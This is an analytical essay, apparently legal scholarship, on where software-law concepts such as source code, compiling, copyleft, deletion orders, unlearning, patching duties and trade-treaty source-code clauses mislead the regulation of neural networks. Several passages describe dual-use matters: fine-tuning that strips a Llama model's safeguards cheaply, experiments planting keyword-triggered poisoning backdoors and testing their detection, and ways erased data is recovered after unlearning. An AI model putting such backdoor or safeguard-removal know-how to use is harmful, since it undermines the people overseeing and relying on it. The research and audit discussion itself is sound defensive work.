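# Where software-law analogies mislead the regulation of neural networks

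## How programs and neural networks are made, and what software law assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on many examples and gradually correcting its errors. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions of weights.

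Software law is older than the commercial use of neural networks. It developed from the 1970s onward, as legislatures and courts worked out how copyright applies to computer programs and programmers wrote licences that rely on that copyright. When neural networks became important, lawmakers, judges and standards bodies borrowed existing software concepts such as source code, object code, compiling, derivative works and open source. Each concept rests on an assumption about how people make, copy or change programs. Only some of these assumptions hold for neural networks, and a rule based on a false one can end up regulating the wrong thing.

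### From source code to object code

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read and change. *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Systems, gives a short example in the language C. The function adder2 takes a whole number and returns that number plus two. Its working line is `return a + 2;`, and a comment above that line explains the function to human readers.

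A processor can run only machine instructions, which are numbers, so a program called a compiler translates that text into them. The compiler gcc translates adder2 into seven machine instructions, fifteen bytes in all. Two of these instructions compute `a + 2`. One fetches the value of a, and the other, with the bytes 83 c0 02, adds two to it. The 02 is the 2 that the programmer typed. If the programmer changes the 2 to a 3 and compiles again, that byte becomes 03 and the other fourteen stay the same. Another version of the compiler may choose different instructions, but they will compute the same sum.

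Compiling a program usually removes its comments and variable names. If the object code is only fifteen bytes long, a patient reader can still work backwards to something like the original source code. This is hard with a modern program, so anyone who copies one is likely to copy all of it literally, according to the treatise Digital Law Online. The same difficulty lets a company sell its object code while keeping its source code secret.

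### One work in two forms

As late as 1982, an American federal judge doubted that copyright covered object code. Franklin Computer had copied Apple's operating system programs so that its own machine, the ACE 100, could run Apple II software. Apple sued over fourteen of the programs. Franklin did not dispute the copying, which was evident because an Apple programmer's name, embedded in one program, appeared on Franklin's disk. It argued instead that copyright could not protect such programs. The trial judge refused Apple a preliminary injunction, citing "some doubt as to the copyrightability of the programs", and questioned whether a copyrighted work had to address a human reader. That idea went back to a 1908 Supreme Court decision, which held that a piano roll was not a copy of the music because hardly anyone could read it.

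The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the district judge in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corp.* (1983), relying on the wording of the Copyright Act. A definition that Congress added in 1980, and that is still in the Act, says a program consists of instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to produce some result. Only object code can work in a computer directly, while source code does so indirectly, through the compiler. The definition therefore covers both, and the court held that a program is a "literary work" in either form, protected against copying from either. The Copyright Office also treats the two as equivalent for registration, but it generally asks for part of the source code, usually the first and last 25 pages, and questions an application that includes only object code.

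The definition rested on an economic argument in the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works' *Final Report*, whose proposals Congress enacted almost word for word. The commissioners reasoned that because a program costs far more to develop than to duplicate, few people would write programs for general sale without legal protection. One commissioner, the novelist John Hersey, argued in the *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* that copyright was an unsuitable and unnecessary way to protect programs in their machine-usable form.

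Copyright does not protect procedures, systems or methods of operation, a limit that matters a good deal for neural networks. Franklin argued that this excluded operating systems. The Third Circuit answered that Apple claimed only its instructions, not the method by which they made the computer work, leaving others free to write different instructions for the same job. If there had been only one or a few ways to write them, the idea and its expression would have merged and the copyright would have failed. The court left that question to the trial judge. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* page also lists algorithms and program logic as unprotected.

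The rule that treats source and object code as one work depends on two facts. A person wrote the instructions and could have written them differently, and a compiler translated them into a form that is also a set of instructions.

### Licences that rest on the copyright

Because the author of a program holds the copyright, the author can let others copy it under certain conditions, as open-source licences do. Permissive licences, such as the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, require little more than credit to the author. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, also require anyone who distributes the program or a modified version to pass on the same freedoms to the next user. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that the author first claims copyright and then adds distribution terms. An author who gave up the copyright could not impose those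 terms, and a company could improve the program and sell the result as a closed product.

A dispute over model-train software shows how much an open-source licence depends on copyright. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project whose software, DecoderPro, lets hobbyists program the chips in their locomotives. The licence allowed anyone to copy and change it, provided that they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company, a commercial rival, used parts of it but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that the words "provided that" made these terms conditions of the permission, so a user who ignored them had no permission and could be liable for copyright infringement. Berquist (2008), in *Breach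 of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses*, summarises the distinction as one between "mere covenants", which are promises with contract remedies, and conditions, which are enforceable through copyright.

The difference between copyright and contract claims is large for free software. Its author has little lost income to claim in contract. Under the law that the court applied, a likely infringement raised a presumption of irreparable harm, which helps to get an injunction, but a breach of contract did not. A contract also binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a copyleft licence loses most of its meaning if there is no copyright in the thing licensed. According to the GNU Project's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information*, an author can copyleft any kind of work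 that copyright covers, software or not.

### From data to weights

A network small enough to write out in full can learn to do what adder2 does. Its architecture, the plan of the calculation, is y = w·x + b, and its two weights, w and b, both start at 0. Its training data are two pairs of numbers, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The training code feeds in x = 1 and gets 0, but the correct output is 3. It squares the difference to get the error, (0 − 3)² = 9, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved. The rate of change is −6 for both weights, so raising either one slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, the code raises both from 0 to 0.6, and the same input now gives 1.2, which is closer to 3. Many such steps on both pairs bring w close to 1 and b close to 2. The network then adds two to any number, including numbers that were not in the data.

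Training produced that 2 from the examples, and nobody typed it. The finished weights file holds only two numbers. The instructions to multiply and add are in the inference code, an ordinary program that loads the weights and carries out the architecture's arithmetic on each new input. In this toy model one can point to b and explain what it does, but in a network with billions of weights, researchers can do that only in part and with much effort.

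Full-sized networks are made in the same way, with more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The larger version has 32 billion weights. Its developers first assembled about six trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), largely from web pages and scientific papers. Training on 5.5 trillion of them took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and general knowledge, the other on long documents. This produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The developers then trained it for roughly nine more days, first on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding good answers. The resulting model reasons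 step by step before it replies. The whole run lasted about 56 days. At $2 per processor-hour that comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research that went into developing the training method.

A working AI system contains more than this. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, lists eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the operator gives the model), operational records and controls, applications, and human labour. The training code and the inference code are programs with their own source and object code, and software law applies to them without any analogy. The data and the weights are harder to deal with because they have no obvious counterpart in a traditional program.

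### What people do with a trained network

Developers seldom start from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which changes its weights and behaviour. An earlier essay, *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), gives the example of an engineer who trains a general model on the lyrics of Stephen Sondheim's musicals to make it write in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. One altered version of Llama, Meta's family of models, lacks the original's safeguards, and a determined person can remove them for less than $200.

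Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with 32 billion weights fills about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At four bits it fills about 16 gigabytes and runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes almost every number in the file, yet the model behaves much as before. The rounded file does not contain enough information to restore the original weights.

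In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one without using its weights. Henderson and Lemley note that researchers have shown this to be fairly easy for anyone who can send the existing model questions and read its answers.

An open-weight release lets anyone download, run and fine-tune the weights, but it need not include the data or the training code. Meta has published Llama's weights but not the training data. A fully open release includes the data and code too. The Olmo developers published their data, code, intermediate weights and training logs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a comparable release for a model with 16 billion weights, including the weights from each major stage of training.

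### Three rival mappings

People who apply software law to networks have to decide what corresponds to what, and they have given three incompatible answers.

One analogy, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made popular in 2017, treats the training data as the source code, training as the compiler and the weights as the binary. It is appealing because people assemble the data, an automatic process turns them into numbers that nobody can read, and users run the result. Nobel and colleagues argue along these lines in their 2024 essay. An outsider who has only the weights can adjust Llama but cannot retrain it or change its architecture. Apple, by contrast, could build its operating system Darwin on other people's open-source software because it had the source code. On this view, an open-weight release is a free download of a binary, and calling it open source is a mistake. But the same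 essay describes training as lossy compression, which permanently discards information about the data. This fits the analogy poorly, because a compiler's output does the same thing as its input.

Another mapping treats the weights as the source code. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, and people who adapt a model usually start with its weights and fine-tune them. On this view, a company that publishes weights has published the source. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls Llama open source, and Nobel and colleagues find a similar equation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 and in recital 102 of the EU AI Act. Some developers also license weights as they do code. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of language models, releases its weights and code together under Apache-2.0, a software licence, and the record of the order in which training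 used the data under a separate data licence. But weights, unlike source code, are not text that a person wrote and can read.

On the remaining view, the weights are more like the settings of a machine, and are neither source code nor binary. Henderson and Lemley suggest that model parameters may be "purely functional" artifacts, which copyright does not cover, and they liken the weights to a procedure, which the statute excludes. The toy network gives this some support, since its file contains only the numbers 1 and 2. But they also describe weights as an artifact that sets out a series of instructions for converting inputs into outputs, which comes close to the statutory definition of a program. If weights are not copyrightable, which is disputed, the rules for source code and object code hardly apply to them, and a licence on the weights is at best a contract.

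### Testing an analogy

The rules of software law have different reasons behind them, so one mapping between software and networks should not be applied to them all. A network may resemble a binary for the purposes of one rule and source code for the purposes of another. It is better to ask, for each rule, which fact about software it relied on and whether that fact is true of the network. Drafters often leave the fact unstated, so one has to look for it in the reasons they gave or in the practice they knew. One also has to ask about a particular component, since a fact that is true of the inference code may be false of the weights it loads.

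The analogy between programs and weights holds for copying. The commission that recommended copyright for programs relied on the fact that a program is expensive to make and cheap to duplicate, and the same is true of weights. The larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million in processor time, but its weights, at 16 bits each, would cross a one-gigabit connection in under ten minutes. The copy would match the original bit for bit and behave identically when run in the same way. Rules that depend on exact and nearly free copying, such as those against the theft of digital files, can therefore carry over to weights.

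The commissioners agreed unanimously that programs needed some legal protection because they were cheap to copy, but disagreed about what form it should take. So the fact that weights are cheap to copy doesn't by itself show that copyright is the right protection for them. The commissioners also expected authors to give programs away only rarely outside academic and government-sponsored research. Open-source software later proved them too pessimistic, and companies such as Meta now give away weights that cost millions to produce. The argument that developers need legal protection as an incentive is therefore weaker than it looked in the 1970s.

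### Grades of regulatory error

A software analogy causes a regulatory error when a law, judgment, treaty or licence relies on a fact about software that is false of neural networks, and as a result covers something its drafters did not mean to cover or fails to achieve its purpose. A rule that merely borrows a programming term, and would have the same effect without it, does not contain this error.

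How serious an error is depends largely on the legal status of the rule that contains it. Errors in rules that are in force are the most serious. Recital 102 of the EU AI Act may be an example, if Nobel and colleagues are right that it oversimplifies what openness means for a model. A recital is not binding by itself, but it guides how courts and officials read the articles that are. Errors are less serious in rules that a government adopted and then withdrew. Those rules no longer bind anyone, though companies may have spent money on compliance and later drafters may copy the text.

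The same article gives the example of California's SB 1047, which would have required monitoring and other duties after release. These duties make sense for a vendor that can still update its product, but the developer of an open-weight model could not perform them, because it cannot patch or recall copies that others have already downloaded. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so the error never bound anyone. A rejected bill like this is evidence of how legislators think, but it should not count as a harm.

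Some errors have only been predicted so far. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to use licence terms to keep hidden labels in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence of anyone who disables the labels. Henderson and Lemley doubted in 2024 that courts would enforce such terms when they are not backed by a copyright. At that time no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, so their prediction had not been tested in court.

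## Is training a neural network like compiling a program?

Karpathy set out the compilation analogy in his late 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He treats a network's source code as the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which he likens to the rough skeleton of a program. Training then "compiles the dataset into the binary".

Karpathy drew his evidence from the way engineers work. Architectures and training systems were becoming standard, so most of the effort went into collecting, cleaning and enlarging datasets. When a network failed on a rare case, its developers added labelled examples of that case and retrained it instead of rewriting code, much as a programmer edits a file and recompiles. But Karpathy also describes training as a search. The developer sets a goal, such as winning at Go, and the computer searches a large space of possible programs for one that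 meets it. A compiler translates a program that already exists, and this difference causes much of the analogy's trouble in law.

The best recent defence of the comparison is an undated essay, *Reading Made-Up Minds*, which argues that "Learning is a compiler whose source is data." The essay concedes that nobody can write the weights by hand and that the source never existed as text. But an ordinary binary also looks like meaningless numbers, and engineers who lack its source code use a decompiler, which translates object code back into something like source code. On this view, researchers who study the inside of trained networks are building decompilers for them. These researchers can already make crude changes to a network without retraining it, as engineers can patch a binary without recompiling it.

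Another defence of the analogy is that engineers now literally compile programs and task descriptions into weights. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes Tracr, which translates programs in a small special-purpose language into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) compile a plain-language description of a task, such as picking out the important lines in a log, into a small neural program. But the survey reports that direct compilation handles only small programs and few kinds of operation. Developers make large language models by training them, so the analogy has to be judged by how well it describes training.

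### What the source settles

A program's source code specifies what the program should do with every input, and the compiler has to preserve that behavior. If the source contains `a + 2` and the object code adds three, the compiler has a bug, and anyone can prove it by comparing the two.

Training data specify outputs only for the examples they contain. The toy network's data paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The rule x + 2 fits both pairs, but so does x + 2 + (x − 1)(x − 2), which turns 3 into 7 instead of 5, and the data cannot show which rule is right. The network learned the first because its architecture allows only a multiplication and an addition. Which of the fitting rules a larger network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training method. The data therefore don't define a complete program for training to translate, so a network's bad answer to a new question is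 not a translation error.

Some training data are closer to a specification than others. Karpathy's 2017 examples included image recognition and games, which come fairly close because somebody had labelled the pictures or fixed the rules for winning. The trillions of tokens of web pages and papers in Olmo 3's first training stage do not come close, because people wrote them for other reasons. The sample answers and rewards in the later stages are more like instructions, so the compiling analogy suits the end of training better than the beginning.

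Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it recognises a cat in a picture, even though every weight can be inspected. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is because most of the information in a working model comes from the world, through the data, and may not compress into anything a person could read.

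### What a rebuild costs

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, the training data took up about 60 terabytes, some 430 times as much. Ordinary lossless compression shrinks English text by a single-digit factor, so the weights cannot hold all of the training data word for word. They can hold some passages, which is why the German case *GEMA v OpenAI* could arise.

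The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Here, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The published figures for Olmo 3 allow an estimate of the time and money required. The main training of its larger version took roughly 980,000 processor-hours and, by the same formula, about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 70-billion-weight model needs six times as much computation, or about 5.8 million processor-hours. That would cost nearly $12 million at $2 per processor-hour and take about eight months on 1,024 processors. For the largest models, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

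The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has about 40 million lines of source code. A standard build uses only part of that code, and a good desktop computer completes the build in a few minutes with about a cent's worth of electricity. If a programmer then changes one file, the build tool recompiles that file and whatever depends on it, often in seconds.

Training has no such shortcut. Each step starts from the weights that the previous steps left, so a document used on the third day affects every later step. A developer who saved a copy of the weights from before that day can restart from there. This saves a lot of retraining when the unwanted data came in late, but little when they are scattered through the run.

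Compiling the same source code twice also gives much the same result. If the compiler and its settings are unchanged, the remaining differences usually come from things like timestamps, and developers can eliminate them. *Echo* (2026), for example, relies on this repeatability to test a model that decompiles machine code. The model's answer passes if the recovered source compiles back to the original machine code, so the model also has to predict the compiler settings.

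A second training run normally gives different weights. Two of the causes, the random starting weights and the order of the data, are easy to control, and SwaFlow's developers recorded and published both. Rounding is harder to control. On most computers (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. When a thousand processors add up their results in whatever order they finish, small differences like this arise and grow over many steps. Developers who keep the same hardware and software can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Otherwise, an inspector who retrained a model to check its developer's account of the data would get different weights even if the account were true. Debian's proposals on rebuilding models face the same difficulty.

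### Tracing a fault and reading the weights

In the adder2 example, the programmer's 2 became one identifiable byte, and a wrong number there could be traced directly to the line that caused it. A network's wrong answer comes from the combined effect of many weights, each adjusted by many examples. Karpathy acknowledges that developers will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they do not. He also notes that networks can fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from their data.

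In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days at Britain's Alan Turing Institute testing how much can now be read from a network's weights. Instead of training a network to play the arcade game Breakout, they first asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write out the network's 20,486 weights in one reply, without running any code. Its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307 points. They then gave Astra's network from an earlier experiment to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and each model translated it into a short Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

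This complete decompilation worked because the network was a compiled program. Astra planned a strategy (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there), then encoded it in 815 weights and left the rest at zero. Ordinary training makes nearly all of a network's weights nonzero, though most are small. Writing weights by hand also worked badly when there was no neat strategy to encode. Astra's hand-written networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same design.

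The two language models could read much less from trained networks. They named the right game every time when given the weights of four small game-playing networks, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Most of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board, and a person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap. The researchers then gave Astra networks for three games that they had set up themselves. It recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the action that hits the mole for one that the player avoids.

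An audit of language models came closer to what a regulator would want. The researchers trained pairs of models and poisoned one in each pair, so that a secret keyword made it write gibberish. From the weights alone, Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added in a short extra stage at the end, Astra was right in only 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model would do. The models had 190 million weights each, a small fraction of the size of a commercial model.

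Researchers who can also run the network learn more, because they can watch its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *Reading Made-Up Minds* lists the main results. Researchers have split activations into millions of readable features, and by amplifying one of them they made a version of Claude insist that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. They have also followed single computations step by step, including one in which a model chose a rhyme several words before writing it. It is fair to call these findings pieces of the program, as the paper does, but together they do not let an auditor predict what a large model will do with an input nobody has tried.

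Decompiling ordinary software is also imperfect, and *Decaf* (2026) notes that decompilers based on neural networks sometimes produce code that does the wrong thing. But an engineer can check the recovered code by compiling it and comparing the result with the original program. The same check on a trained network would require a readable program that does what the network does, and so far researchers have such programs only for very small networks.

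### Orders to delete models

Even if removing the unlawful data and rebuilding the model would be expensive, a regulator can order the whole model destroyed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began doing so in 2019. According to a history by the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete any algorithms or equations that came "in whole or in part" from those data.

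The wording became more precise in the case of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and developed face recognition. The FTC's 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of users who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information it had collected from the app's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

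The FTC's order against Everalbum does not depend on the compilation analogy, and it fits how neural networks work. A company can often cut an offending module out of ordinary software and keep the rest, but the influence of particular photos is spread across a network's weights, so the FTC treated the model as inseparable from its data. Under the order, Everalbum could still train a new model on photos it had permission to use, which was realistic because a face-recognition model is cheap enough to retrain.

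The phrase "in part" causes difficulty when the model is large. If a million tokens of unlawfully collected text went into the 70-billion-weight model above, they would make up one fifteen-millionth of its training data. The wording would still require destroying the whole model, which would cost about $12 million to replace in computing alone. Destroying one company's file would also leave intact any copies, fine-tuned versions and distilled models that other people hold, unless the order binds those people too.

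The FTC has since become more reluctant to require deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that under its former chair, Lina Khan, the agency often required companies to delete data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he kept the option open. That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid that required no deletion. In 2014, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, and certified this to the agency in April. It is not known whether anything derived from those models survives elsewhere.

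South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, used the remedy in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether Apple customers had enough money to cover their purchases. The model's data came from another payment company, Kakao Pay, which had handed over details of about 40 million users. Kakao Pay sued to overturn the sanctions against it, and the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against the company in June 2026, Edaily reported.

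### Removing data without retraining

Deletion orders punish past wrongs, while Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation creates a routine duty to erase people's personal data at their request in certain circumstances. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a model doesn't store its training data in rows. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, so each update makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Other methods add a second goal of preserving the model's other abilities. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the data.

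Researchers often test these unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They first fine-tune a model on the facts, so they know exactly what it should later forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports an evaluation that included four such methods, applied to the 1% of the data chosen for forgetting. On plain questions, the models forgot to varying degrees. Questions reworded to draw out the information succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% for a model that had undergone no unlearning.

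*ShadowBench* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which unlearning fails. It tested three methods on two models, each with eight billion weights, using direct questions that named the subject and indirect ones about linked knowledge. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the most effective method cut the overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the true answers from 0.31 to 0.11, but accuracy on the indirect questions fell only from 100% to 65%. With Meta's Llama 3, indirect accuracy dropped to 40% or less, but accuracy on a sanity check also fell, from 100% to between 37% and 52%, because the methods had damaged the whole model along with the targeted knowledge.

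Forgotten information can also come back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work, including a 2025 finding that quantisation can restore what unlearning had erased. Quantisation rounds a model's weights, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.507, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5 and the change disappears. Deeb and Roger, also in 2025, were among those who found that a little further training on related material brings the knowledge back. The 2026 paper adds a way to recover private information from the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, without further training or access to the model's weights.

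In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report similar results from a broader benchmark of six methods on three models and two datasets. The methods leaked information they were meant to remove when a question needed several steps of reasoning, and again after light further training. The most encouraging result is in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026). Its method, DareU, resisted relearning on TOFU better than competing methods, but still fell short of full retraining.

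Tests of unlearning also have flaws that make it look more effective than it is. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, a study of models that handle images as well as text, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks rely on synthetic facts added by fine-tuning, while real knowledge from the main training stage may behave differently. They also found that methods which seemed to work often failed on held-out examples of the same concept. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds that researchers often check for side effects on subjects far from the deleted one, where damage is least likely.

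A company can therefore often use unlearning or output filtering to stop a model from giving a particular answer to an ordinary question. That may satisfy a rule about what a service tells its users, but not one that requires the data to be erased. A company that must prove erasure has few options besides retraining the model.

### Patching and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, including through security updates, and keep a list of the software components in each product. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting took effect in September 2026, and most of the rest applies from December 2027.

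The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers an app with a neural network inside it, and for most of the app's parts the rules work as intended. If the inference code has a bug that attackers can exploit, the manufacturer can find the faulty lines and send out a corrected version. The rules fit the weights less clearly, because the Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", which does not obviously describe a file of numbers. But a flaw in the weights can still be a flaw in the product. If the product is also a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. That requirement expressly covers attacks that poison training data.

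Suppose someone has poisoned a model so that a secret keyword triggers harmful behaviour. In a conventional program, the equivalent is a few lines of code that an engineer can find, delete and confirm to be gone. In the Turing Institute's experiments, a leading language model could sometimes tell which of two networks was poisoned, but could not find the keyword. A manufacturer can block the keyword if it knows it. Otherwise, it can fine-tune the model on clean data and retest it, which makes the behaviour less likely but does not show that it is gone. The list of components may not help either, because poisoned training documents are not software components.

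The Act's wording allows for this, because a manufacturer can address a vulnerability without removing its cause. But an authority enforcing the Act would be wrong to expect a patch for every flaw in a model, or to accept an update as proof that a flaw was gone. These errors are only predictions for now, because the duty to fix vulnerabilities does not apply until December 2027.

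## Source code as the thing regulators inspect and trade treaties protect

Before an authority can order a fix or a deletion, it has to know what a product does, and for software the usual way to find out is to read the source code. The source code contains every instruction the machine will follow, so a skilled reader can work out what the program does even if its maker would rather hide it. The best-known success involved Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose engine software kept nitrogen oxide emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, writes in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that American academics went through the code and found the section responsible.

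Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, calls source code the starting point for an audit because it discloses "the rules, weightings, and logic the developer chose to embed". This fairly describes a hand-written scoring formula, but the developer of a neural network doesn't choose its weightings, because training sets them.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision-maker to account. Reading a program does not always reveal how it will behave, and the published program may not be the one an agency actually ran. They thought this kind of review especially unsuited to machine learning, because the code shows only the learning method, while the decision rule is learned from the data. They proposed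 that agencies instead use cryptographic techniques to commit to a rule in advance and later prove that each decision followed it, without publishing the rule.

### What an inspector learns from each part

Training code determines little about what a network learns to do. The same code that trained the small network to add two would have trained it to double its input if the training examples had paired 1 with 2 and 2 with 4.

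Suppose an inspector suspects that a bank's network for scoring loan applications treats people from one district unfairly. The bank hands over its training script, which shows what inputs the network receives and how the bank measures the network's errors. The inspector may find a fault in the ordinary code around the network, such as a line that subtracts fifty points for certain postcodes or a cleaning step that records a missing income as zero. If the inspector finds no such fault, they still do not know how the network scores applicants.

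The training data are more informative than the source code. If a lending network was trained on the decisions of loan officers who refused applicants from one district more often than others with the same income, it has probably learned to do the same. Leaving the postcode out of the inputs may not help, since the network can often infer the district from an employer or a bank branch. But such data are only grounds for suspicion, because many different rules fit them.

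The weights and the inference code together determine every score the network will give. In a model with a single weight for each input, the inspector can look up the weight for the postcode. In a network with several layers, no single weight gives the postcode's effect on the score, and the Turing Institute's experiments recovered only part of what even small trained networks do. The weights are useful mainly because the inspector can compute with them. With a copy of the weights, or full access on the bank's machines, the inspector can run the network without its surrounding filters, watch its activations, and calculate gradients, which measure how the score would change if each input changed slightly. Gradients help the inspector search for the applications that the network handles worst.

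Testing is the most direct way to answer the inspector's question. The inspector takes 10,000 applications from other districts, copies each one with only the district changed to the one in question, and submits both versions. If the network refuses 700 of the originals and 1,200 of the copies, it disadvantages the district, whatever the code looks like. But testing covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to try. By a common rule of thumb, if n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the network could still fail in about one of every thousand cases, and the tests would almost certainly miss a failure triggered by a secret keyword that no ordinary application contains.

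In *Written evidence* to a House of Lords committee in 2024, Jones, Collins and colleagues call access to weights, activations and gradients "white-box", and access to code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box". An auditor with neither can only send the system questions, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Jones and colleagues warn that such black-box audits can create unwarranted trust in a system, and that the developer often decides how much access an evaluator gets. Experts still disagree about how much access a sound audit needs.

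### Clauses in trade agreements

Trade negotiators, by contrast, have tried to limit governments' access to source code. Some governments, with China the usual example, have made foreign companies reveal proprietary technology as a condition of selling or investing there, a practice that exporting countries call forced technology transfer. In response, binding treaty clauses since 2018 have forbidden each government to make people or companies from the other country hand over their software's source code or let officials see it.

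Trade agreements that promise to protect source code differ in what they add to that promise. The CPTPP covers eleven Pacific countries and, more recently, Britain, and the USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. Irion reprints the source code clauses from both and from the EU–UK trade agreement, and Kushe describes those in India's agreements with Britain and the EU.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | When it still may |
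|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | Under commercial contracts and in patent cases; it may also order changes to the code |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code of any software, and any algorithm expressed in that code | When a regulator or court needs it for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
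| EU–UK, Article 207 | Source code of any software | When a court, a competition authority or a regulator protecting the public's safety online requires it; general exceptions can cover certification |
| India–UK, Article 12.15 | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not the same algorithms in another form | For investigations, inspections, enforcement and court cases, with a footnote on "algorithmic accountability" |
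| EU–India, Article 9.9 | Source code, including that of software inside products | For investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court cases that serve a legitimate policy aim; also for competition remedies |

The CPTPP clause covers the least software but gives authorities the fewest grounds for demanding access to code. Its text comes from the 2016 Trans-Pacific Partnership. The clause lets a government order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but it does not let officials inspect the code to check compliance. For that, the government would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, where it bears the burden of proof.

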